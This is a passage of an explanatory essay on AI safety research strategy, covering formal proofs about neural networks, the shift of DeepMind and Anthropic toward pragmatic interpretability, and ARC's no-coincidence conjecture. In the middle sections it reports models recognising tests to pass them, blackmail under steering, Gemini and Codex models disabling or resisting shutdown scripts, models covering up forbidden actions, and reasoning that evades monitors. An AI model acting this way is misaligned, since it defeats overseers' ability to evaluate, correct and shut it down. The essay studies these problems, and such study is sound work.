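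These guarantees are also narrower than those for the four-number task. The verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff estimated the range of possible activations separately at each layer instead of deriving it from the input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents algorithms that find a small part of a vision model and prove that this part agrees with the whole model, but only within a chosen region of inputs.

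### Replies to the problem of scale

Gross doesn't expect useful proofs about today's deployed models as they stand, beyond those that run the model on many inputs and merge nearly identical cases. He still gives several reasons to think the approach isn't hopeless.

One option is to change the network, either by fine-tuning it to suppress the noise or by arranging its features systematically. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for 100,000 features means comparing about 5 billion pairs. If the directions followed a known pattern, a short calculation might check all the pairs at once. Gross sees no fundamental obstacle to this, though he expects it to be very hard and to make sense only where the stakes justify the effort. Nobody has yet shown that a large model would remain as capable after such changes.

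Another approach is to prove what one can about the structured parts and use sampling or heuristic arguments for the rest. This avoids the worst-case sums but gives up the certainty of a full proof.

Gross also defends proofs as a way to measure the quality of explanations, even where the guarantees are weak. In a 2024 talk, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross asked what people would need to trust a system that explains networks automatically, since it might learn to produce explanations that only sound right. Some tests give a perfect score to "the whole network" as an explanation, though it explains nothing. A proof based on that explanation would be as long as the computation of running the network on every input, so its length would reveal the problem. This seems to be the best argument for the work so far, because it doesn't depend on ever proving anything about a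 frontier model.

A guarantee about average accuracy also does little to rule out rare catastrophes. The 95.3% bound leaves 4.7% of sequences unproved, although the networks fail on only about 0.08%. It therefore can't exclude a failure that occurs once in a million inputs. Gross answers that these proofs already divide the inputs into cases, so one could give the dangerous cases more weight without changing the method. He admits that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

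### What machine-written proofs change

In early 2025 Gross thought that AI systems could already reason well enough to prove ordinary software correct, and that most of the remaining work was engineering. He estimated that a proof takes 10 to 100 lines for every line of code, so the 30 million lines of the Linux operating system would need at least 300 million lines of proof.

Output on that scale is now realistic. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned a roughly 15,000-page proof into 43.1 million lines for the proof checker Lean in 24 days. At that rate, 300 million lines would take about five and a half months. In November 2026 the company followed this with *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

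AI now does similar work on software. In *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a coding agent proved several theorems about a program that people had partly verified by hand. Lean checked every proof, but the researchers still had to check that the theorems said what the researchers intended. This result supports the way Gross prefers to get guarantees in high-stakes settings, which is to have an AI write a simpler program for the job and prove things about that program rather than about the AI.

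Automation would remove one bottleneck in proofs about networks themselves. Gross says nearly all of the work in these proofs goes into bounding error terms, and that the same techniques recur from one task to the next. Machines are well suited to such repetitive work. But a proof checker certifies any valid bound, however weak. One of the 102 strategies guarantees an accuracy of only 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) contains Lean-checked theorems about how errors spread through a compressed model, yet describes its multi-layer figure as "not a worst-case guarantee". The crosscoder recipe already replaces hand-written arguments in principle, but its bound for a whole model is still vacuous.

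AI could help more by finding better arguments than by writing out known ones. The algebraic trick that doubled the proved accuracy took ingenuity, and a program searching for similar tricks would have a clear score to improve. It could also search for better explanations, or for ways to retrain a network so that its errors are easier to bound. However, if the errors in a network cancel only by chance, even the shortest proof of a good bound may be almost as long as one that runs the network on every input. Nobody has worked out the best guarantee possible for a given proof length, even for the four-number networks, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 70% and 99.9% could be closed by better proofs.

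## The case for short-term empirical work first, and the reply

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers who want powerful AI to go well should pick problems that bear directly on that outcome, test their ideas on today's models and use the simplest method that works. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Both teams were writing about interpretability in general rather than theory, but several of their reasons also apply to the theoretical agendas.

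### A test that stopped working

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this with a steering vector. To make one, researchers run a model on two contrasting prompts, such as one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and take the difference between the activations. Subtracting this vector while the model runs makes it less likely to treat its situation as a test. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time.

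A single pair of prompts was enough to do this, without a theory of Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work researchers had put into them. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by the head of the Google DeepMind team, uses the case to argue for testing interpretability on concrete tasks.

The 8% is imprecise. The vector might include some concept related to bad behaviour, in which case it would have caused some of the blackmail it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it. Lindsey's team found that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail, so the measured rate probably depends on the choice of vector.

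### Feedback from proxy tasks

Google DeepMind recommends starting with a goal that would make AI safer, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Researchers can't study future models, so they choose a proxy task, an experiment on a current model that shows whether they are getting closer to the goal. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether another group can discover it. A proxy task is useful only if success would make researchers more confident of reaching the original goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

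The team also does research out of curiosity, but it tries to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. It wants its work to pay off within ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in two to five years. But even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would still expect research with frequent feedback to make faster progress for the same effort.

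This view comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 improving them, and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The team learned more from testing autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing particular knowledge from a model. They were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model recognises a name.

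Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute.

The usual scores understated this problem. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and would have had a loss of 2.13 if trained with a tenth of the compute. An autoencoder that raises the loss to 2.13 then cancels the benefit of 90% of the compute. But researchers often compare this with the loss after deleting the layer's activations. If that loss is 10, the autoencoder "recovers" 98% of the difference between 10 and 2.0. Bushnaq's estimate is from 2024, but at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind still saw no sign of the error going away.

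By contrast, very simple methods sometimes worked well. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction to follow. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain the behavior in every model.

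### Anthropic's reasons

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change in Anthropic's interpretability team. The team's main project had been to decompose models into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. The team now gives more attention to work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science of how models think and generalise.

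One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore thinks monitors that inspect activations directly are more urgently needed. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents often need to find out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

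The decline in monitorability weakens part of Google DeepMind's case for simple methods. DeepMind's shutdown investigation was easy because Gemini wrote down its confusion, and future models may not write theirs down. But Anthropic's response is to develop better monitors now, without waiting to understand the model completely.

Some researchers are more optimistic about complete understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to blame superposition for the incoherent neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model. They had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but with a better architecture and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions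 of weights. This is a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still far from predicting a model's behaviour. But if the hypothesis is right, Google DeepMind was too pessimistic about superposition, one of the obstacles it lists.

### What carries over to theory

Google DeepMind holds projects on toy models and tiny language models, such as GPT-2 Small, to a higher standard because researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. This objection applies directly to theoretical work on random MLPs and transformers that find the largest of four numbers, since these models are even less like frontier models than GPT-2 Small is.

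Two results also support the preference for simple methods. A direct search beat ARC's method on rare outputs in small transformers, and suppressing formatting features in one reward model worked about as well as patterning did in another reward model.

ARC does get regular feedback, because it can compare its estimates with results from sampling. But this is the kind of score that misled Google DeepMind about autoencoders, since nobody knows whether a smaller error on a random network is progress toward a safe AI system. ARC at least has a fixed standard to meet, which the autoencoder researchers didn't have.

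The failures of sparse autoencoders matter less for ARC, which doesn't assume that concepts correspond to directions, than for the proofs that start from crosscoders. Google DeepMind has found similar weaknesses in crosscoders.

Google DeepMind suspects that networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and is willing to leave the messy part unexplained. ARC doesn't have this option, because Christiano wants to capture all the structure a model has learned. He expects to handle larger models by using more compute rather than leaving out detail.

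Nanda also doubts that researchers will ever understand models well enough to provide "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability", as *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him. His doubt applies to proofs as well. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, says that detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time should be good enough if other techniques fill the gaps. Such a monitor would catch roughly 81% of a model's uses of concepts, which could be enough if the misses are random. But if developers train a model against the monitor, dangerous thoughts could become concentrated in the other 19%.

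### Is there too much basic science?

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic replied that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and limiting themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years would have distracted them. The critic thought that much of the AI safety field had given up on solving alignment and settled for marginal improvements.

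A defender of the pragmatic approach answered that almost all progress comes from marginal improvements, and many small reductions in risk can add up to a large one. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity about intelligence had helped create the dangerous technology.

Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its researchers disagree about how much. It claims that such work attracts more people than it should, so the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering networks. These numbers support the claim about interpretability, but they don't show that too many people work on theory.

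### Why Christiano wants a backup now

Christiano agrees with much of this. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that most alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. He supports work on new methods because the existing ones could all fail together.

He divides most current research into three kinds. Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise well, but all their methods could fail if very capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards. Others monitor models and limit what they can do, which stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI assistant points it out. A third group looks for signs of misalignment, but developers would still need a way to fix any misalignment it finds.

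If ten methods each had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of all ten failing would be about one in a thousand. But if a single fact about capable models could defeat all ten, adding an eleventh of the same type would hardly help. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, where "break down" means that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

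Governments and developers could then try to delay the most dangerous systems. Christiano thinks this would probably gain months or years rather than decades, and that a four-year delay is less likely than not. People would spend much of that time responding to immediate threats. AI would help, but its strategic and conceptual work might still be "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. Researchers might also not understand its ideas quickly enough to trust them. Christiano therefore wants people to do as much of the thinking as possible in advance.

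One objection is that theorists would prepare for the wrong kind of AI. Christiano points out that in 2016, before transformers existed, he wrote about large neural networks trained with reinforcement learning, and he thinks that description fits the AI of 2026 well. He expects smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI, so he doubts that researchers would get many new ideas from watching current methods fail.

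Google DeepMind also expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, but concludes that work on current models will remain useful. Evaluation awareness gives some support to both sides. Researchers predicted it for years before models showed much sign of it, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But the steering vector came from experiments on a model that already showed evaluation awareness.

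### Checking the figures

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Success would mean automatically finding explanations for models trained on real data, and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. Counting some smaller benefits as well, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

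If we leave out the smaller benefits, the calculation is

$$\text{relative reduction in risk} = \Delta p \times r,$$

where $\Delta p$ is how much ARC's current work raises the chance of success, and $r$ is the share of takeover risk that success would remove. Christiano says only that success would reduce the risk "by a lot". If it halved the risk, $\Delta p$ would have to be 4 percentage points to give a 2% reduction. This is consistent with a 10% chance of success, as long as about two-fifths of that chance depends on ARC doing the work now.

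A backup helps mainly when other methods fail, so $r$ depends on how much of the risk comes from those cases. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and a breakdown leads to a takeover half the time. Breakdowns then account for 12.5 of the 20 percentage points of risk. If ARC's success removed three-quarters of those 12.5 points and nothing else, $r$ would be about 47%, close to the half assumed above.

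The 10% is harder to justify. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that there is a less than even chance that finding them is feasible. If these probabilities are 90% and 40%, there is a 36% chance that both are true. For the overall chance of success to be 10%, ARC must then have about a 28% chance of finishing in time if both are true. Anyone who expects superhuman AI very soon should use a lower figure. If the overall chance of success were 1%, and success halved the risk, ARC's work could reduce the risk only from 20% to 19.9%, even if success were impossible without it.

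Some of Christiano's other statements are harder to reconcile. He calls it "fairly likely" that existing methods could work in principle but that a takeover happens anyway because developers don't use them well enough. A commenter asked how this fits with his overall takeover risk of 20–30%. If the overall risk and the chance of a breakdown are both 25%, the chance of a takeover without a breakdown is at most 25%, and it is that high only if breakdowns never lead to takeovers. "Fairly likely" was probably too strong. Christiano replied that people might avoid a takeover in either case, and that he only meant that success wouldn't be easy even if existing methods can work.

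Christiano also says that the potential to improve existing methods is one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC's. In the example above, 7.5 percentage points of risk come from cases where existing methods could have worked. He estimates that a project that reduced this part of the risk by about 5% would do as much good as ARC.

ARC's case is stronger because it might find out within 6 to 12 months if its approach is failing. That would limit the time lost, but only if ARC is willing to stop. Suppose a full attempt takes three years and has a 10% chance of success, but researchers abandon half of all failing attempts after one year. The average attempt would then last about 2.1 years. Google DeepMind similarly sets time limits on its research, and accepts that some kinds of research need longer ones.

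### Objections from readers

One commenter thought Christiano was much too optimistic about current methods. The critic argued that most alignment work consists of rewarding models for vaguely good behaviour, and that none of the techniques developers use has a chance of scaling much further. As evidence, the critic said that different developers' models had caused recent cybersecurity incidents at similar rates, even though the developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts this kind of training among existing methods and is more optimistic that adjusting it will help. If the critic is right, the case for a backup is stronger.

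Another reader questioned whether ARC's approach was so different, since it also tries to understand how models generalise. Christiano agreed that it does, but said that other researchers adjust training and hope the model behaves well in new situations. ARC wants a loss function that measures what the model would do in situations developers can't create in a laboratory. This might work even if ordinary training always produces models that game their tests. His argument depends on this difference, because ARC's work would be of little use as a backup if it failed for the same reasons as other approaches.

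Other readers asked whether ARC's methods would cover models that keep learning after release, or many AI agents interacting over a long time. One warned that a compact explanation of how an AI does something could help developers build more efficient AI. This would offset some of the benefit, and Christiano doesn't list it as a separate downside in his estimate.

### What changes when AI can prove theorems

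AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. ARC is trying to take advantage of this. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and it is hiring someone to automate its work as quickly as possible. AI also largely wrote the entries to its contest on random networks.

AI progress could be a reason to postpone theory. If a proof would take a researcher six months today but an AI could find it in an afternoon two years from now, the researcher should probably work on something else now. This argument makes sense for problems that are already precise, such as whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling on very deep random networks.

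But many of ARC's difficulties have come from questions it can't yet state precisely. It has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and no satisfactory list of properties for a heuristic estimator. A proof checker can't verify that a proposed definition captures the right idea. This is the kind of conceptual work that Christiano fears AI will continue to do badly.

Theoretical work may also be slow even with AI that can prove anything. ARC has already had to replace its main question once after finding it unproductive. Suppose it needs six more attempts, and people take a month each time to understand the results and choose a better question. That would take six months even if every proof were instant.

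In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) doubts there will be so much time. CA23 believes that Anthropic plans to build the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead over competitors for alignment research. But CA23 expects this lead to be less than a month. If so, researchers who had put off the conceptual work would have time for at most one attempt.

Theory may nevertheless be safer to delegate to AI than most other alignment research. With machine-checked proofs, people only have to check what each theorem states, but when an AI argues informally that a model is safe, they also have to check the reasoning.

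AI speeds up experiments too. Google DeepMind reports that agents can already do some interpretability investigations, and a proxy task with a clear score is as easy to delegate as a theorem. Automation therefore doesn't settle whether theory or empirical work should come first. Within theory, it seems best for people to focus now on choosing and defining the questions, and to leave more of the proofs to AI.

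## Does every network behaviour have an explanation?

ARC's programme depends first on Christiano's bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations. If he is wrong, a network could perform well for no reason that anyone could write down, and an estimator that relies on structure would have none to use.

### A principle from pure mathematics

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) uses the example of the claim that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random sequence. When he wrote, nobody could even rule out that the digits are all 0s and 1s from some point on, but mathematicians were almost certain that π is normal. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a visible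 bias within the first million digits. He calls the general rule that there is a reason for anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence the no-coincidence principle.

He also gives an example of a coincidence that did happen:

$$e^{\pi\sqrt{163}} = 262537412640768743.99999999999925\ldots$$

The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is so close to a whole number that the odds of this happening by chance are roughly one in a trillion. It is this close because it equals a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers $640320^3$ and 744, and whose other terms are extremely small.

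The no-coincidence principle differs from induction. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, induction would suggest that later digits follow the same pattern. The principle implies only that the pattern has a reason, which may or may not apply to later digits. It therefore suits ARC, which doesn't allow its estimators to extrapolate.

Christiano makes a similar claim about computation in general. Someone might find that a search algorithm works 99% of the time when a rough calculation suggested 1%. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their calculations to roughly agree with it. Neural networks are an exception, but he thinks this is only because they are much more complicated.

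This is a good track record, but researchers choose what to study. Gowers restricts his principle to natural statements, which mathematicians are good at recognising, and a language model's weights are not natural in this sense.

### How many coincidences to expect

One commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC post, objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. If a simple program stops after exactly 100 steps, for example, there may be no further explanation of why. The commenter thought that mathematicians use taste to avoid such cases, and that no formal rule could replace it.

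Hilton hopes to replace it with counting. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen on average, and none of those needs an explanation. A coincidence needs an explanation only when someone can describe it in $n$ bits and its probability is far below $2^{-n}$.

### The computational conjecture

ARC looked for a setting where it could state this precisely. It first considered logic circuits that output 1 on every input, but these don't work because many natural kinds of random circuit almost always compute a constant. A verifier could also check such a circuit fairly reliably by running it on a few inputs, without any explanation.

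ARC settled on reversible circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, states the conjecture for a circuit $C$ that maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. The circuit has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier $V$ that takes a circuit and a string of advice $\pi$, runs in polynomial time, and satisfies two conditions:

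- For every circuit $C$ with the property $P$, some advice $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V(C, \pi) = 1$, which means that the verifier accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

A random circuit here has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates. Each layer divides the $3n$ wires among its gates at random, three to a gate, and each gate is a random choice from the $8! = 40{,}320$ reversible functions of three bits.

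The advice is like a proof, except that the verifier may accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as it doesn't do this for too many random circuits.

### How unlikely the property is

When $n = 3$, a circuit has 512 possible inputs, and 64 of them end in three zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of the 64 has a one-in-eight chance of giving an output that ends in three zeros, so we should expect about eight such outputs. If we treat the 64 as independent, the chance of getting none is $(7/8)^{64}$, or about 0.0002. For general $n$ the chance is

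$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n},$$

which is already about $10^{-445}$ for $n = 10$.

To meet Hilton's standard, the property must be so unlikely that we wouldn't expect any circuit to have it by luck. This is true of ARC's random circuits when $n$ is at least 16. At $n = 16$, there are about $2^{92{,}700}$ ways to build a circuit, and each has about a $2^{-94{,}550}$ chance of having the property. At $n = 15$, a search through all the circuits would find a huge number that have the property by luck.

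Some large circuits do have the property, such as one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. In effect, the conjecture is that every such circuit has some structure that short advice can point out, though the structure may be much less obvious than in this example.

### Why a proof is out of reach

One input is enough to show that a circuit lacks the property, but showing that a circuit has it is much harder. We can turn any ordinary circuit $D$ with $n$ inputs and one output into a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of $n$ bits, $(x, y, z)$. The new circuit changes nothing if $D(x) = 1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $D(x) = 0$. If $z$ starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when $D(x) = 1$, so the new circuit has the property exactly when $D$ never outputs 1.

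A problem is in NP if a short certificate can confirm the answer "yes", and in coNP if one can confirm the answer "no". Deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in coNP. If the conjecture required the verifier to reject all circuits without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Hilton says ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks NP and coNP are not equal.

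The verifier's task is much easier at 99%, because it can accept any circuit that looks unusual. For example, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property, and the verifier may not be able to determine whether it does. The verifier can accept all such circuits because they are very rare among random ones.

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out that some enormous circuit has the property by pure luck, which is extremely unlikely but may be impossible to disprove. ARC still thinks that someone could realistically find a verifier that probably works.

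The conjecture would also be hard to refute. If NP = coNP, there is a verifier that accepts exactly the circuits with the property, so the conjecture is true as long as the property is rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in computer science.

A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that all have the property but need advice that grows faster than any polynomial. One commenter pointed out that nobody could exhibit such a family, because a proof that its members have the property could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that a refutation might instead show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying it.

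### Evidence so far

ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that have the property, and Neyman reports that the reason they have it was obvious from looking at them. This is weak evidence about large circuits. The experiments were a reply to a question about circuits with only $n$ layers. Such circuits may not scramble their inputs thoroughly, which would make their structure easier to see.

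ARC has also found a simpler setting where the principle is provably true. The setting is a random graph with three groups of $n$ points, where each pair of points from different groups is connected with probability about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 points in each group, the expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a thousand, so a graph with well over 10 million would be an outrageous coincidence. Hilton describes a verifier that can recognise all such graphs from short advice while accepting almost no random ones. It runs in time proportional to the number of connections. Other researchers extended the result to polygons and to matrix permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to reveal much about explanations in general.

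*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. The proof combines verifiers in rounds, each of which reduces the share of circuits wrongly accepted. If each round halved that share, ten rounds would reduce it from 1% to about 0.001%. The advice and running time may grow very quickly as the share shrinks, so the result doesn't imply NP = coNP. But the stronger version is harder to believe, and the post leans towards the view that the original conjecture is false. Neyman says many theoretical computer scientists agree.

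No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared by late 2026. In a preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC says that its belief in its overall agenda depends at least partly on the conjecture, but that it hasn't worked on it directly for a while.

### Random networks as a test case

Reversible circuits are quite unlike neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for random networks that could replace them. A coincidence is surprising only if a network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent.

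They studied wide networks with Gaussian weights and no biases, scaled so that the variance of each pre-activation stays at 1. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activations on two different inputs have correlation $k$. In the next layer the correlation is

$$k' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_1)\,\phi(z_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2]},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $k$. If $k = 0$, the numerator is the square of $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]$. Uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated only if the activation function $\phi$ has an average of zero on Gaussian inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this condition is also sufficient. If $\phi$ is nonlinear and has zero mean, the correlation between any two inputs shrinks exponentially with depth, unless one input is a multiple of the other.

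The tanh function meets the condition, but ReLU and GELU don't. With ReLU, the correlation between two initially uncorrelated inputs rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and continues to rise towards 1. The ReLU networks in most of ARC's estimation experiments are therefore unsuitable for this version of the conjecture. Subtracting the ReLU's mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, fixes this. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 over the next three layers.

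The result is limited because it relies on an approximation for wide networks that ignores terms of order $1/n^2$. The remaining dependence between outputs also shrinks only polynomially with width, whereas it is exponentially small for reversible circuits.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs. A network has the property if none of the $2^n$ inputs made of $1$s and $-1$s gives an output whose coordinates are all negative. As printed, this property isn't rare. Each input has a $2^{-n}$ chance of an all-negative output, so the expected number of such outputs is one, and if they are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have none. So no verifier could accept all networks with the property and reject 99% of random networks. One possible repair is to check only half of the output coordinates. The expected number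 is then $2^{n/2}$, and the chance of none is about $e^{-2^{n/2}}$. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Explanations as large as the network

Even if an explanation always exists, it might be too long to be useful. The conjecture allows advice of any polynomial length. For a network with a billion weights, advice as long as the square of that number would have $10^{18}$ entries. ARC thinks advice only slightly longer than the circuit would be enough, but the conjecture doesn't require this. The advice also doesn't have to describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

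Under surprise accounting, part of an explanation can be a lookup table of memorised facts. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* pointed out that predicting text well takes a vast amount of knowledge, so such a table might make up most of the explanation of a language model's low loss. The commenter already expected this and didn't see how confirming it would reveal dangerous interactions between the model's rules of thumb.

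ARC replied that its explanations would include learned facts, for example that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". This is consistent with Hilton's counting rule. A billion weights of 16 bits each have $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, and some of these could produce very unlikely behaviour by chance, so the no-coincidence principle doesn't guarantee an explanation shorter than the weights. A long explanation could still help a program estimate rare failures, but only if the explanation also describes how the facts interact.

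In 2026, ARC's best guess was that structure is a kind of compression. Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program with the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describes the network completely. But using this description requires repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests an explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. He calls these ideas half-baked.

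### Is a universal theory the right target?

In a comment on ARC's overview of its research, one critic accepted that ARC was asking useful questions but doubted that heuristic arguments should be the foundation for everything else. The critic compared the agenda to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to base all of physics on cellular automata (grids of cells that follow simple rules), which may be interesting without being the right basis for physics. Similarly, understanding independence better would not necessarily show which of two interpretations of a network is correct.

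The critic expected real networks to be special in ways that a general theory would miss. They might have rough symmetries, for example, or behave differently at different scales. Physicists developed some of their most successful theories by noticing that many different materials behave alike, then working out what those materials have in common. The critic thought physicists would have made little progress if they had tried to analyse every possible magnet. As a test for ARC, the critic asked which independence assumption would explain how an image model produces the random-looking texture of a cat's fur.

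Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since ARC began this work, and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation in a loose sense, but thought ARC had probably focused too much on one specific version. He also argued that interpretability based on human-readable stories had done little to beat simple methods on practical tasks. The critic replied that most science would fail this test.

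They also disagreed about which assumptions are safe. ARC avoids relying on special features of today's networks because future training might remove them. The critic answered that some assumptions in physics hold under any small change to a system and fail only in ways that people would notice. If trained networks have similarly stable features, a theory could rely on them without covering every possible computation.

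After this exchange, ARC conceded part of the point by adopting the matching sampling principle, which allows a different estimator for each architecture. But the principle still covers all architectures and all possible weights, which is more than safety requires. Dunbar and Aaronson would treat a refutation of ARC's original conjecture as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that AI models probably contain some. However, the conjecture could fail because of a few strange circuits that gradient descent would never produce. So although ARC says a refutation might lead it to change direction, the networks that developers train could still have explanations.

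## Can explanations be found at the cost of training?

Even if every network's behaviour has an explanation, ARC has to find it using an amount of compute that developers would accept. ARC is betting that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano considers this the riskier of ARC's two bets and gives it less than even odds. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated patterns, so Christiano hopes it can also find their explanations, once someone works out how to set up the search.

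He describes this as a hypothesis about how the computation needed for training and for explanation grows. Suppose that training a network takes $C$ operations and explaining it takes $C^{1.1}$. Explaining a toy network with $C = 10^{12}$ then takes about 16 times as many operations as training it, and explaining a large model with $C = 10^{26}$ takes about 400 times as many. A method could therefore look practical on small networks and still be useless on the large ones that matter.

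Some mathematical conjectures are also awkward for ARC's position. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, mentions the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of four, $n$, there is an $n \times n$ table of $1$s and $-1$s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple heuristic argument and couldn't find one. ARC was therefore committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that no one has found.

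ARC has long known about this risk. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls finding explanations the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there is "no simple intuitive story" for why it should be feasible. In that post, ARC expected faster progress on formalising what an explanation is and on checking whether a particular output happened because of it. ARC has finished neither, so it was too optimistic even about the parts that looked easier.

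### Programs that nobody can read

Cryptography gives a reason to think that looking for structure in a network's weights only after training can fail. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a program that scrambles other programs without changing what they do. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart.

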